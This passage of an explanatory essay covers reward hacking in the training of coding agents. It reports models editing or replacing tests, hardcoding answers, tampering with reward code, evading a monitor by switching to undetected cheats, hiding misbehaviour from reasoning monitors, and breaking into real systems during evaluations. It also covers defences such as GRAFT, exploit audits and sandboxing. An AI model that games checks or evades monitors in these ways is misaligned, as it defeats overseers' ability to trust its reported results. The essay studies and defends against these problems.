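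This result could overstate or understate the problem for rule-breaking. The attackers searched deliberately for whatever KataGo had failed to learn, and an ordinary coding task has no such opponent. But KataGo's training did not reward it for keeping its weakness, whereas an agent that finds an undetected variant of an exploit earns reward for it. The agent's own training can therefore find and reinforce such variants without an attacker.

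### Keeping the lesson in training

The nine rounds also provide some evidence that a program can keep its old defences through further training. Each new version of KataGo could beat the attackers from every round so far, at least when it searched a little. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which still contained games from every earlier round.

Osei's cleaning robot shows the opposite, since its deliveries declined when new experience displaced the demonstrations. The two systems are very different, but both results suggest that what a system learns is more likely to last when the examples it learned from stay in the training data.

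Once an agent stops committing a rare penalised act, training has nothing left to penalise. Later training on other tasks changes the same parameters and could make the act more likely again. If the penalty is still active, it will apply again as soon as the act reappears, but if the developer has moved on to environments without that check, the act will go unpenalised.

### One form of cheating, or all of them

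Penalising one exploit could make an agent less inclined to cheat in general, or only in that way. Denison and colleagues examined this question in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by training language models on a series of tasks in which the models could earn reward dishonestly, starting with mild offences such as flattering the user. Some models then occasionally altered the code that calculated their own reward, though they had not been trained to do so. Retraining the models not to game the milder tasks also made this tampering less common, so the effect extended beyond the penalised behaviour, but it did not eliminate the tampering.

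In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a worse outcome with a checker that could detect only one kind of cheat. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles from the Countdown game. The model received two files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and had to return both. It earned full reward if its solution passed the test it returned. It could replace the test with one that accepted anything, delete the check that each number was used once, or swap the puzzle for an easier one.

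A monitor, a program that flags suspect attempts, detected every replaced test but none of the other cheats. Before reinforcement learning, the model replaced the test in 2.0 per cent of attempts and deleted the check in 1.6 per cent. Training without a penalty taught it to replace the test in most attempts. When flagged attempts were penalised, it never replaced the test but deleted the check in about 26 per cent of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would not have seen these deletions. The size of the penalty made little difference.

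This follows from the payoff condition, because the penalty made one cheat unprofitable while another went undetected and was already common enough for training to sample it. The same thing happened in a much simpler task, where a small model answered questions such as the colour of a banana and earned a bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected every word except "indeed", and under a penalty the model learned to say "indeed" consistently.

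Ward and colleagues then tried the Qwen models on HumanEval and LeetCode, two collections of programming problems that they had modified to allow similar cheats. The table gives totals across the different cheats they report.

| Model | HumanEval: tests that accept anything | HumanEval: other cheats | LeetCode: tests that accept anything | LeetCode: other cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
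| Trained without a penalty | 26.3% | 2.9% | 19.2% | 43.7% |
| Trained with a penalty | 0.5% | 6.9% | 0.4% | 38.9% |

The penalised cheat stayed rare in both new settings, even though the monitor played no part there. By that measure the model had unlearned it, which is a better result than the Go programs achieved. The penalty clearly removed this method of cheating, but there is little sign that it removed the tendency to cheat. On LeetCode, the model was more than three times as likely as the original to cheat in other ways, mostly by writing the expected answers into its program, which it had never practised in the Countdown puzzles. The difference between the two trained models is uncertain, because the averages come from only three training runs and the results varied a good deal between runs.

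Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning carries a similar risk. The model may keep misbehaving but stop mentioning it, as Baker and colleagues pointed out in 2025.

### Knowledge that a penalty leaves behind

An agent may also have to remember a forbidden act to avoid it. Suppose a coding agent finds an obscure bug in the scoring system and the developer penalises every attempt that uses it. If the agent learns to avoid this bug in particular, its parameters must contain some information about the bug. In a different context, that information might help it exploit the bug.

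An experiment with Pythia-160M, a small language model, showed that this can happen. The training data contained 2,560 passwords, each made of 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26. Training on ranked pairs of responses made these passwords less likely than random ones after the word "regular". Further training then taught the model to produce 95 per cent of them after the word "reverse". The other 5 per cent appeared only as text to avoid.

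The model still became better at producing those passwords after "reverse". At its peak, it gave their tokens a probability of roughly 4.3 per cent, about 13 per cent higher than the 3.8 per cent expected from guessing. It had apparently learned a general rule that "reverse" calls for the forbidden passwords, and applied it to passwords it had only ever learned to avoid.

The effect is tiny, and producing it required an artificial set-up. Part of the network had to stay fixed during training, the effect disappeared when too many passwords were held back, and it occurred in only some of the models tested. The result shows that a model can learn usable information from penalised text, but it doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary training.

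So a network may still hold information about a behaviour that has a low probability. A similar problem arose with shared records, where agents copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected, but information in a network's parameters can't simply be deleted like an entry in a record. If a developer can fix the bug itself, that is safer than teaching the agent to avoid it.

### Putting the cheating where it can be removed

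Ward and colleagues propose letting the model cheat during training but controlling which part of the network learns from the cheating. They use *gradient routing*, which sends the updates from chosen examples to chosen parameters. Their version, GRAFT, starts by adding two small groups of neurons to every layer of a trained model. One group is meant to hold what the model should keep, and the other what it should lose.

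The original parameters stay fixed. The model attempts each task with both groups switched on. If the monitor flags the attempt, the update changes only the second group, at double strength. Otherwise, it changes both groups. After training, the developers delete the second group. They also train the first group by itself on separate programming problems where cheating is impossible, so that the model still works without the second group.

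The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading it. In the Countdown puzzles, the model kept replacing the test in up to 38 per cent of attempts, and the undetected cheats did not spread. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model has less to gain from finding another cheat when an easy one still earns reward. The penalty, by contrast, closed off the easy cheat and left the hidden one as the best remaining option.

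After the deletion, the model cheated in 1.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.7 per cent before reinforcement learning. It also solved roughly 16 percentage points more of the puzzles when cheating was impossible. On the modified LeetCode problems, its total cheating rate was 9.9 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the original model and 39 per cent for the penalised model. When the researchers trained the same extra neurons without directing the updates, the model still cheated in about 22 per cent of attempts after the deletion, so directing the updates accounted for most of the effect.

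In a further experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating sessions were labelled. They then tested models on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to cheat. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest sessions each cheated in about 30 per cent of tasks. This is a hard test because the prompt asks for the behaviour, but the result comes from a single training run. Ward and colleagues also point out that refusing to cheat on request isn't always desirable, because the model is then ignoring an instruction. Without the prompt, most of the methods they compared cheated at similarly low rates.

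GRAFT still depends on the monitor catching examples that resemble the ones it misses. If the second group learns only about replaced tests, deleting it will leave other cheats in place. The method also needs some honest successes. In one toy task, the model came to cheat on every attempt, so training had no honest work to reinforce, and after the deletion the model had learned nothing useful. A penalty did slightly better there because it gave honest attempts some value. Even in ordinary cases, deleting the neurons can remove useful skills, and GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty.

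The design of the comparison also favours GRAFT. Ward and colleagues chose environments in which a penalty was known to produce undetected cheating, and they didn't measure how common such environments are. When cheating was possible on only half of the Countdown puzzles, inoculation prompting worked about as well as GRAFT. Their monitors in the reinforcement-learning experiments followed simple fixed rules, whereas a developer might use another language model, whose mistakes would be harder to predict. Deleting the neurons doesn't change the tasks, so if the model later trains in an environment where replacing the test still earns full reward, it can learn to replace it again.

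## Why does this concern those who oversee AI?

Developers and regulators can't read every attempt an agent makes in training, so they rely on summaries, above all the share of tasks the agent passes. If the agent can pass by cheating, that share can rise while its work gets worse.

Suppose a coding agent edits the tests in 5 per cent of its attempts, and these attempts always pass undetected. In the rest it tries an honest repair, which works 40 per cent of the time. So 43 per cent of its attempts pass, but only 38 per cent repair the program. Training then raises the share of attempts with edited tests to 50 per cent, while the agent's skill at honest repair stays the same. The pass rate rises to 70 per cent, while the share of attempts that repair the program falls to 20 per cent.

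Drift toward an undetected exploit raises the training reward, which makes it harder to notice than the many other training faults that lower it. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a system for training coding agents, describes a run in which the agent stopped using its tools. Its average attempt shrank from about 19 turns to one, and the training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050, so anyone watching the reward would know that something had gone wrong.

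Penalties can distort an inspector's other figures, as they did when Ward and colleagues' model switched to a cheat that the monitor couldn't detect. A second detector that isn't used in training gives a less biased estimate of cheating, but only if developers don't adjust the training until that detector also stops flagging cheating.

### Who recognises the problem

The general worry is a decade old. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, lists reward hacking among five research problems and gives the example of a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it sees no mess. Another of the five is scalable oversight, or how to supervise an agent when fully checking its work every time takes too many resources. The paper's discussion of reward hacking covers any reward that an agent can game, whether or not the agent has been losing.

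Public bodies describe this risk in broader terms. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lists lawlessness and misalignment with human intent among the model propensities, or tendencies, that developers should consider when they assess risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, warns that models increasingly find loopholes in evaluations. An agent that edits tests would fit either description, however it was trained.

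Anthropic comes closest to naming failure as a cause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) reports that flawed training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. These include environments that are "impossible to solve without cheating", where every honest attempt loses. The company also asks outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it, because agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline. Neither statement separates the effect of losing from the effect of a rewarded exploit, since an impossible task with a loophole involves both.

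Anthropic reports that in February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model that had not yet learned these habits, and changed the training environments. This is more thorough than penalising the behaviour, because the restored parameters never learned it. But it works only if someone notices the behaviour while a version without it still exists.

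By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April and flagged over 10 per cent of them for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach the model to hide its real reasoning.

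Another pause followed in the summer, after Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built an automatic monitor for them, designed so that the model would not gain by evading it. Some of the environments were still on hold when the company published its account.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Safety cases* are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn,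 OpenAI also wants agents to find and repair flawed environments so that models cannot score well by reward hacking. This concerns reward hacking in general and does not single out losing attempts.

### Asking a model to beat the tests

Before training, a developer can use a second model to look for loopholes. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests. The attacking model was given the bug report, the tests that a repair must pass and the first 30 lines of the correct repair, which it was not allowed to submit. It then proposed up to three patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug.

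Rajan ran the patches and compared the behavior of each one that passed the tests with that of the correct repair on further inputs. A patch that passed but behaved differently counted as an exploit. One exploit configured encryption only for the exact file names that appear in the test.

| Attacking model | Tasks with an exploit | Tasks where the exploit fails on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
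| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the correct repair | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. The last column is the stricter count, because a patch that differs from the reference on some other input may be a valid alternative. The last row is closest to the situation of an agent in training, which doesn't see the answer.

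The first version of the study, in June 2026, gave 28.6 per cent for Sonnet 4. Rajan lowered this figure after finding that, in three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had been asked for a wrong answer but had passed only by submitting the correct repair.

An audit of this kind addresses the payoff condition. It finds tasks where an exploit can win undetected, and a developer who repairs or drops those tasks removes the exploit's advantage over honest work. The audit misses any exploit the attacking model fails to find, and the gap between the two models shows how many that can be. A set of tasks that passes this year's audit may still contain many exploits that the next model trained on it can find.

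The repairs can cause new problems. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, then ran them on the correct repair. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected it. In training, such a test would turn every legitimate success into a loss, and any remaining loophole would be the only way to score. Running each new test on a known correct repair is an easy way to catch this fault. Asking another model whether the repair worked is much less reliable. In one run, the judge model marked seven of eight tasks as repaired, but executing the tests confirmed only one.

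The 49 tasks come from only two software projects, and developers mainly use the collection to evaluate agents, so its rates may not hold for training tasks. Rajan therefore examined 873 recorded attempts that another group had used to train a coding agent by imitation. All were included because they had passed their tests. A reviewing model judged 60 of them, or 6.9 per cent, to be wrong repairs. In one, the agent's code checked for the random numbers that the test would generate and looked up the answers in a table the agent had written. No person checked these verdicts, and a second model judged more of the repairs to be wrong.

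### Closing the known routes

Du and colleagues started from faults they had encountered while building their training system. Their agents repair old bugs in real software projects, and each bug already has a known correct repair. The table lists the faults and how common they were before the researchers dealt with them.

| Fault | Incidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the project's history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to a single entry while the agent works |
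| Agent downloads the correct repair | 1.9% | Block network access with a program the agent cannot change |
| Agent edits test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits |
| Checker applies the correct repair itself | 2.5% | Remove the task |
| Checker needs network access | Not measured | Package everything the checker needs |
| Project fails to build | Not measured | Report a failed set-up, not a score of zero |

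Hiding the history and blocking the network both address the sampling condition, since the agent can't copy a repair it can't reach. Undoing edits to the tests addresses the payoff condition, because the agent can still make the edits but no longer gets any reward for them.

The last repair keeps training from penalising honest, sensible work when a project fails to build and the attempt scores zero. Du and colleagues leave such attempts out of the update, along with those that run out of time. Together these made up between 2.4 and 7.1 per cent of attempts, depending on the harness. But the exclusion could let an agent avoid the penalty for losing by stalling until time runs out, much like the game-playing agent that ran away from its opponent.

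Du and colleagues also screened the tasks for difficulty to get groups with mixed results. They had a model try each task four times and kept those it solved once, twice or three times. In the unscreened pool, 72.7 per cent of tasks were never solved. The screen should also reduce the risk of drift, because it removes most of the tasks on which honest attempts almost always fail.

However, the screen relies on the same tests as training. If a task has no honest solution but the model cheats successfully in two of four attempts, the task looks moderately difficult and the screen keeps it. Rajan's results give some reason to worry that this happens. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, agents passed 63.5 per cent of the time on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit and 25.7 per cent on the others. Most of that difference reflects whether anyone can pass a task at all, but a screen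 that discards tasks nobody passes would still tend to keep the exploitable ones.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that their defences address the failures they observed and don't guarantee protection against others.

### Searching again during training

The Chinese company Xiaomi set up a procedure to search repeatedly for leaked answers. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of language models, agents often looked up published fixes instead of working from the bug report. One agent, asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer release and read the fixed code.

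Xiaomi first removed leftover files that revealed solutions, cut the project histories short and isolated the environments from the network. It then used a "hack agent" to look for other exploits, and the agent found many that the researchers hadn't seen in training. The researchers fixed these and reran the agent, repeating the process until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

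Before reinforcement learning began, Xiaomi also tried to make the model less inclined to cheat. It took examples of the model's own reward hacking, had the model identify the faulty reasoning and rewrite that step, and trained it on the corrected versions. This makes the agent less likely to try an exploit. The company says the training improved the model's behaviour but gives no measurement of the effect.

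Before using a programming task, Xiaomi also had an agent attempt it four times and gave the results to an auditing agent. The auditor looked for wrong solutions that passed and correct solutions that failed. Finding correct solutions that failed protects honest work from being penalized.

During training, a grading model compared the attempts at a task. If it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked answer, it set that attempt's score to zero before the advantages were calculated. In a group of eight attempts, for example, two might pass honestly, one might pass by cheating and five might fail. Xiaomi's method subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score without dividing by the spread.

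| Attempt | Advantage before correction | Advantage after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | +0.625 | +0.75 |
| Cheating pass | +0.625 | −0.25 |
| Honest failure | −0.375 | −0.25 |

The correction makes the cheat's advantage negative. It also reduces the penalty on honest failures, because the cheat had raised the average they were compared against.

The correction does less on tasks where honest attempts always fail. If seven attempts fail honestly and the eighth cheats, the correction gives all eight a score of zero, so the cheat isn't penalized. An agent could keep trying exploits on such tasks without penalty, and any that the grader missed would earn a large advantage.

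Confirmed cheats stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout training, but each update used about 25,000 attempts, and 2 per cent of that is about 500. The figure also includes only cheats the grader could confirm. The grader was looking for leaked answers, so the low share is reassuring about those, but much less so about methods nobody had thought of.

Xiaomi's report includes one comparison that bears directly on drift, between models trained with and without a grader that ranks passing solutions by quality. Under pressure to pass more tests, the models trained without it increasingly hid errors, relaxed input checks and changed settings specifically for the evaluation. Some of these workarounds break an implied rule, and others are just poor workmanship. The models trained with the grader tended to write smaller, more precise repairs. Xiaomi gives no rates and didn't vary how often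 honest work failed, so the comparison is better evidence about what the grader rewarded than about the effect of losing attempts.

### Faulty tests or faulty agents

A sceptic could reply that the problem lies in the tests. An agent that passes a broken test has done what its training rewarded, so the developer should fix the test and not worry about the agent. This is clearly right for some of the faults. When the checker applies the correct repair itself, every attempt passes, whatever the agent does. Many of the wrong repairs that Rajan found were only incomplete, as you would expect from an honest programmer with a weak test suite.

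But fixing a test doesn't undo what an agent has already learned from training on it. Mythos Preview kept writing notes to a reviewer in tasks that had no reviewer. Hacker Opus carried out attacks in simulations, and Anthropic reports that the same model misbehaved less in those simulations before it was trained on 80 exploitable environments, as did several of the company's public models. Training in the flawed environments therefore changed how the model behaved elsewhere.

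Such habits don't always spread to other situations, as Yudelson and Ivanov's results showed. A badly prepared task can also mislead even a well-trained agent. Anthropic says that in its own incidents, Claude's instructions wrongly said it had no internet access, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic still considers Claude's willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task a fault in the model.

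### Do planted temptations exaggerate the risk?

Ordinary workplaces rarely have a log file that points to the answers, so a model that cheats in most CheatBench settings might not cheat often at work.

Du and colleagues and Xiaomi both found shortcuts that nobody had planted, and agents often took them. But the tasks are unusual in another way, because they use bugs that someone has already fixed. An agent can look for the published fix, which doesn't exist when a programmer asks it to fix a new bug.

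The best evidence for the objection comes from Rajan's check of 1,344 passing solutions by leading models on DeepSWE, a newer programming benchmark. Rajan found only 12 of them, or 0.9 per cent, to be wrong. The true number could be higher, because Rajan counted a solution as wrong only when running it exposed an error and three reviews by language models agreed. Even so, the rate is far below most cheating rates in planted tests, and some of the 12 may be honest mistakes.

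So the objection is right that planted tests overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But the tests can also miss cheating. Phan and colleagues stress that a low score on CheatBench shows only that an agent didn't take the planted opportunities. Suspicion doesn't seem to explain the results, since agents that said they suspected the test was about honesty did not cheat less. An overseer can reasonably use such tests to compare models or to see whether a change in training helped, but not to estimate how often a deployed agent will cheat.

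### Would better checks be enough?

Some checkers are already hard to beat. Rajan had an agent attack the checkers for 61 scientific tasks in a benchmark called Terminal-Bench-Science, with an hour for each task and instructions to try at least three kinds of attack. The agent didn't beat any of the checkers. When a checker measures the result itself and the agent can't tamper with the checker, the agent may have little left to exploit.

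Programming tests are harder to perfect. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and found exploits in 23. Developers need thousands of tasks and keep adding new ones, and human reviewers make mistakes. At Anthropic, they sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

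Checks on the finished model have failed too. In a later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. It has since added a reward-hacking test with no permitted solution, to measure directly what an agent does when honest work cannot succeed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access to the model.

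Better checks are still worthwhile, because every exploit they catch reduces the reward for cheating. Alternatives such as inoculation prompting and gradient routing also have gaps. Laboratories have responded by adding more safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It also monitors most uses of those models and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. Isolation limits the damage a cheating agent can do, but training can still reward cheating inside the sandbox.

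Someone must also be willing to stop a training run whose score is rising. Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 summarises them, a colleague who did not help write the safety case writes a dissenting report on it, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time. If no monitor detects an exploit, there is no alert, and stopping the run would depend on a reviewer who distrusts a good result.
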